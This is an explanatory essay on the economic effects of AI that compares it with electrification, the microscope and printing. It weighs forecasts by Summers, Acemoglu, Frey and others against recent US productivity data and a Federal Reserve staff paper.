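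The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas responded to the insiders in September 2026. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that they consider double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent more plausible. That would still be a historic change. Over a seventy-year life, incomes would grow to four times their starting level at 2 percent a year, and to about 22 times at 4.5 percent.

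Summers described himself as "in between" the two camps but named no growth rate. That leaves a wide range, which includes the views of Moll and Imas and Jones's more hopeful projections. Summers is closer to the insiders on self-improvement, since he takes the feedback loop seriously and expects it to matter soon, but he shares conventional economists' doubts about how far it will raise growth.

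More evidence that AI is speeding up AI research may not lead the camps to agree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

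## How economists judge the comparisons, and what the productivity data show

Using AI to build better AI is one example of using AI to invent things. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. They conclude that it resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which is close to Summers's position, though they are not replying to him. But AI has so far had little visible effect on US productivity, and the figures cannot yet show whether its gains are delayed or simply small.

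### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

The light bulb brought a one-time gain in productivity. Once bulbs were cheap, workplaces gradually installed them, and people who could see better worked faster and had fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster while bulbs spread. When every workplace had them, the gain in output per hour remained, but growth returned to its old rate.

The dynamo led to further inventions, such as factories laid out around individual motors. Each raised productivity as it spread, and the overlapping gains kept growth higher for longer, as economists expect of a general-purpose technology. The compound microscope made research more productive. Such a tool can keep growth higher indefinitely unless, as Jones suspects, ideas are also becoming harder to find.

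Suppose the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope each raise output per hour by 10 percent in their first ten years. The light bulb then adds nothing more. If the dynamo's follow-on inventions bring two more decades of 10 percent growth, its total gain is 33 percent. If the microscope keeps up that pace for sixty years in all, its gain reaches 77 percent. Someone with only the first ten years of data could not tell them apart, so Baily and his co-authors instead look at how people use AI.

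Economists had to reconcile surveys of AI adoption that seem to conflict. The US Census Bureau found about 9 percent of firms using AI, while the consulting firm McKinsey found 72 percent. The Census Bureau asked a representative sample, made up mostly of small firms, whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. McKinsey asked mainly large companies whether they used it in at least one business function, such as marketing. Both figures can be right if large companies use AI far more than small ones, and use it more in support work than in their main business. McKinsey also found that more than 80 percent of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

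As examples of follow-on inventions, the economists cite coding assistants, new ways of controlling robots, and software for hospitals and banks. Some of these examples are weaker than they look. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, JPMorgan Chase had already reported that its contract-review software saved 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers.

To test the microscope comparison, they consider whether AI helps researchers observe, analyze, communicate and organize their work, and look for signs of this in patents and earnings calls. The evidence has grown since. Carollo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and what they call the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP when it appears, so AI could be transforming some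 kinds of research well before the effect shows up in productivity figures.

Baily and colleagues call their findings "an encouraging sign" and do not estimate the size of the gain. They acknowledge that generative AI may be no more important than earlier advances in information technology, whose effects are already part of the normal growth rate. Machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones all matured during years of modest productivity growth.

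### What printing did for European cities

Summers has compared ChatGPT to printing, which is on the same economists' list of general-purpose technologies. Economists have found little evidence of the printing press's effects in estimates of productivity or income per person for the period. Jeremiah Dittmar looked for effects in individual cities instead, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011).

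Dittmar compared European cities where printers set up a press between 1450 and 1500 with cities where they did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the populations of the early-printing cities grew about 60 percent faster than in otherwise similar cities. If a city without a press grew by 30 percent over the century, a similar city with one would have grown by 48 percent.

Dittmar found that the early-printing cities had not been growing faster before the press arrived, which is evidence against the possibility that printers simply chose cities that were about to prosper. He also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed his press, to estimate the effect of printing. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier, whatever their prospects, because the craft spread outward from there. This method also indicated that printing made cities grow.

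Such a large local effect could easily disappear in national figures. Most Europeans lived by farming, and books were a tiny part of what Europe produced. Income estimates for the period are also rough. And some of the cities' growth probably came from people moving in, which makes a city larger without necessarily making Europe richer.

The printing comparison therefore gives little reason to expect a national productivity boom. If AI is like printing, it could greatly change some places and professions while barely affecting the national figures for decades.

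### Reasons to expect less

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, objects to relying too heavily on electrification as a precedent for AI. He is criticizing other writers, not Summers, and he agrees that electricity is a good precedent. But he gives equal weight to the years after the Second World War, when productivity grew rapidly without any radical new technology to drive it, and to the 1990s, when the boom brought by computers and the internet ended disappointingly early.

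The postwar boom may fit Summers's view better than it first appears. American firms and households spent those decades making fuller use of electricity and the motor car, both much older inventions, so the boom may have been partly a delayed effect of them. The short computer boom is harder to reconcile with his view, because Summers himself compared the present to 1995. If AI follows that precedent, productivity growth will pick up for about ten years and then fall back.

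Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, expects productivity growth from AI to fall short even of the computer boom. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that computers made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could generally trust the result. A spreadsheet might contain a wrong number, but its arithmetic was correct. AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or a computer program, and its mistakes can look plausible. An expert still has to check it, and Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax".

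Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a memo, and AI can draft it in a few minutes. If checking the draft takes three hours, the lawyer can produce about three times as many memos. If the lawyer has to reconstruct the reasoning and look up every case, checking could take eleven hours, longer than writing the memo without AI.

Frey cites one study in which AI raised productivity and one in which it lowered it. Customer-support workers, whose tasks were fairly standard, became about 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19 percent slower with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting it, waiting for it, and reviewing and correcting its output.

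METR's trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable at programming since then. Software can also check some of AI's work, for example by running tests on a program. As errors become rarer, people can check a sample instead of every line. These improvements weaken Frey's argument most where accuracy is the only problem, and less where somebody must take responsibility for the result. For example, a court may still require a lawyer to read the brief, however reliable the AI has become.

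Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that AI's economic gains will be large. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over the next decade. He thinks firms will profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1 or 1.5 percent.

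A standard approximation shows how the estimate can be so small:

Gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects 5 percent of tasks, a productivity gain of 0.55 percent implies an average cost saving of about 11 percent on those tasks. If AI instead cut costs by 30 percent on 20 percent of tasks, the gain would be 6 percent, or about 0.6 percentage points a year for a decade. The result depends almost entirely on the share of tasks affected and the average saving, and both could rise as AI improves.

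The calculation also leaves out the benefits of doing things that were impossible before. Acemoglu says AI would have a larger effect if it let workers take on new tasks instead of only speeding up existing ones. If AI also makes research more productive, as the microscope did, today's list of tasks is a poor guide to its long-run effect. Acemoglu's number is therefore more persuasive as a forecast for the next few years than as a limit on what AI can do.

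### What the productivity data show

The Federal Reserve staff paper came out in November 2026, but Carollo and his co-authors completed most of the analysis in June. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the paper, companies planned more than $1 trillion of investment in new data centers in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, spending related to data centers reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2 percent of GDP. About half of such spending goes to imports, so it raises American output by much less than the total amount spent.

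AI use has spread less evenly. About 20 percent of firms use it by the Census Bureau's measure, and 58 to 78 percent in other surveys. More than 40 percent of workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it daily. Companies tend to limit it to a few functions, such as marketing and human resources, and relatively few use it in research and development.

The staff economists find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to factors that came before generative AI spread. The timing supports this explanation. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was about a month old and few firms could have reorganized their work around it.

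More recent official figures do not overturn this conclusion. The table uses US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data to compare recent labor productivity growth in businesses outside farming with growth in earlier periods.

| Period | Growth in US labor productivity, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 |
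| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The 2024 figure comes from CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, and the 2025 figure from a BLS release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest annual figure. Productivity has grown more slowly since 2024, even though AI use has continued to spread. If AI were already the main cause of productivity growth, one would expect that growth to have sped up.

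Growth in a single quarter can be misleading. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, the rate was 5.2 percent, and it fell to 1.8 percent in the next quarter.

Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) explained the recent strong productivity growth without mentioning AI. They said output was growing well while weak hiring and a slowly growing labor force held down hours worked. AI could be one reason for the weak hiring. The Federal Reserve paper cites a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. But those jobs are a limited share of employment, and the Federal Reserve paper finds only small and mixed effects on the labor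 market as a whole.

Frey gives a much lower figure, 0.2 percent over a year. He calls it labor productivity, but it is almost certainly total factor productivity. He links to a page on that measure at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and he says the figure excludes the effect of running people and machines harder, an adjustment the bank makes to total factor productivity.

Frey's figure is compatible with the BLS data, which show labor productivity 2.5 percent higher in late 2025 than a year before. Labor productivity also rises when firms give workers more equipment or run it harder, as they might during an investment boom. Frey's figure still supports his case, because economists usually look for a new technology's gains in total factor productivity. But it covers only a year, and the J-curve could be lowering it.

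The most promising sign is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. Output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) suggests the faster growth may be an early effect of AI, because the sector's average since 2010 was 7.7 percent a year.

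The sector produces very roughly 5 percent of GDP, so an extra 6 percentage points of growth there would add about 0.3 points to overall growth. That would be substantial, but it may come partly from selling AI rather than from using it well. Data centers produce a great deal with few employees, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody in publishing or telecommunications works differently.

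### Late gains or small ones

Summers's March 2024 forecast of no "productivity miracle" looks right so far. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the past year, slower than during the computer boom and far below the roughly 5.6 percent a year in American manufacturing in the 1920s. The forecast can't be judged until March 2027 at the earliest, and the BLS will publish at most one more quarter of data before then.

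Acemoglu would also have predicted no productivity miracle, so the forecast's success does not favor Summers's view over his. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, so if AI follows electricity's path, it should have added almost nothing to productivity by now. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds at most 0.15 percentage points a year to GDP growth. Either effect would be too small to detect in the productivity data. For comparison, in March 2026 a lower count of hours worked and one more quarter of growth raised the BLS figure for average annual productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

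The productivity data are evidence against the prediction that AI would transform the whole economy within three or four years of ChatGPT's release. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI will bring a large gain later or only a small one. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, accepts the Federal Reserve paper's finding but still expects gains later, and adds that businesses will be eager to report them. Someone who shares Acemoglu's view can accept the same finding and expect little more.

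Comparing firms may settle the question sooner than national statistics. If the gains are large but late, firms that have redesigned their work around AI should begin to outperform similar firms that have only bought access to it. Few firms have done this redesign, so there is not yet much to compare.
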